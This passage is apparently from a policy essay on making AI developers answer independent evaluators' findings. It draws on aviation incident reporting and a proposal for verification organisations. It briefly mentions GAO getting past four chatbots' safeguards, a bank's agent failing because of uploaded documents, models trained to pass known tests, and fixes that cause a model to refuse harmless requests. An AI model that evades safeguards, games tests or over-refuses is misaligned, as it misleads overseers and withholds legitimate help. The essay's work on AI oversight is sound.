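Regulators have already applied older consumer law to AI systems. Kota describes a case in which the Federal Trade Commission accused the photo app Everalbum of deceiving users about facial recognition and about what happened to their photos after they deactivated their accounts. The resulting order covered the deletion of photos and of models or algorithms developed with them. A regulator can therefore take a model out of use without a special AI law, but usually only after someone has complained and investigators have built a case, which is slow when a test result needs an answer within weeks.

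### How aviation follows up a finding

Civil aviation has a faster procedure. Under a 2014 EU regulation, pilots, engineers and other aviation staff must report specified safety problems within 72 hours. If an organisation identifies an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary analysis and any planned action within 30 days and, in principle, its final results within three months. The regulation also protects people who report honest mistakes, because staff who expect punishment would keep quiet.

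If the authority finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that sets out the inspection or repair and a deadline. Owners may not fly an affected aircraft unless they comply. After two crashes killed 346 people, the US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. It let the aircraft return in November 2020, but only after approving Boeing's new flight-control software and ordering operators to install it along with other changes.

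*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) overstates the case when it cites aviation as an industry that rejects manufacturers' own assurances and requires independent certification. The US regulator had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing employees, and the aircraft was approved with a fatal flaw. AI regulators could most usefully copy aviation's procedure for handling a problem once it comes to light. Someone has to report the problem, someone has to analyse it by a deadline, and an authority can keep the product out of use until it has checked the repair.

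The comparison with aviation has limits. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI capabilities change quickly and that experts disagree more about what an evaluation should measure than about an airworthiness standard. A cracked wing is clearly a defect, but testers and developers can disagree about whether a model's answer was harmful. Enforcement would be easier than in aviation for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off within minutes, while an airline may need months to repair a fleet. It would be impossible for a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers, because nobody can switch off every copy.

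### Should developers have to respond?

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for AI. An independent verification organisation would be a private body that assesses AI systems under the supervision of a public body. If the verifier found a problem, the company would have to document its fix and submit the record to both bodies. The verifier would then test the system again.

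Under this proposal, the company and the supervisory body would receive the full report, while the public would get a structured statement of what the verifier examined, the overall result and its limitations. If a finding concerned both the developer of a model and a business using it, each would receive the part relevant to its own system. This would help the bank, whose agent failed because of uploaded documents. The fault might lie in the outside developer's model, the bank's instructions, or both. The bank needs to know how the model behaves in its app, but not the developer's trade secrets, and the developer needs to know about any weakness in its model to repair it.

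#### The case for a duty

A compulsory reply would remove the main uncertainty in the Belfer figures. A company that quietly fixed a flaw would have to tell the verifier and the supervisory body, and one that decided not to fix a flaw would have to explain why. Retesting would also catch repairs that failed or blocked only the exact attack in the report.

Evaluators depend on developers for access. NPR describes a lopsided power dynamic between the two, and potential conflicts of interest, in the absence of uniform rules. If the law required developers to respond to findings, evaluators wouldn't have to risk their access by pressing for a response.

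Replying to findings would be a small burden at first. The 179 significant findings in the Belfer study appeared over 42 months, or about four a month for the whole industry. The number would probably rise if evaluators knew that companies had to reply, but companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars could afford to answer far more. Repairing a model can cost much more than writing a reply, and a rule that applied to every developer would reduce the disadvantage to those that pay for repairs.

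#### The case against

Some findings are wrong or apply only to the conditions of the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. A company required to act on every finding might fix a problem that never occurs in use and create another, such as a model that refuses harmless requests.

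A duty to answer evaluators could also give developers a reason to avoid being tested. If the duty applied only to companies that invited evaluators in, a developer could escape it by refusing them access or insisting on an exit clause, and the most open companies would carry the heaviest burden. A law would have to prevent this by guaranteeing evaluators some access or by covering every serious published finding, whether or not the company had cooperated.

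Companies might also learn to write replies that merely satisfy a form, and to train their models to pass the verifier's known tests. Legislatures may be slow to change a test or deadline once they have written it into law, which is half of the dilemma that Ziosi and colleagues describe.

#### Answering and repairing

Most of these objections apply to requiring developers to fix what evaluators find, not to requiring them to respond. A company that thinks a finding is wrong can say so, and the evaluator may learn something. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) got past the safeguards of four chatbots in 2026. The developers responded in writing, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance.

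The better rule would therefore require developers to respond to every serious finding by a deadline, saying whether they accept it, dispute it or have decided to tolerate the risk. Details that would help attackers could go only to the regulator. An order to repair or withdraw a model should require stronger evidence, such as a second team reproducing the failure, and should come from a public authority rather than the evaluator who found the flaw. The Commission already has much of this power over frontier models in the EU.

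To check whether a repair worked, the verifier could repeat the attack, try variations on it and send some honest requests, as the bank's testers did. It should choose the variations and requests without telling the developer beforehand.

Without waiting for a law, the bank could agree in its auditor's contract to answer each finding within ten working days and to let the auditor retest every repair. Negotiating with the model's developer is harder, because one bank is a small customer. The bank could at least ask for a named contact, a deadline for replies and notice of any change to the model. If the developer refuses, the bank could count that as a reason to keep the upload tool switched off.
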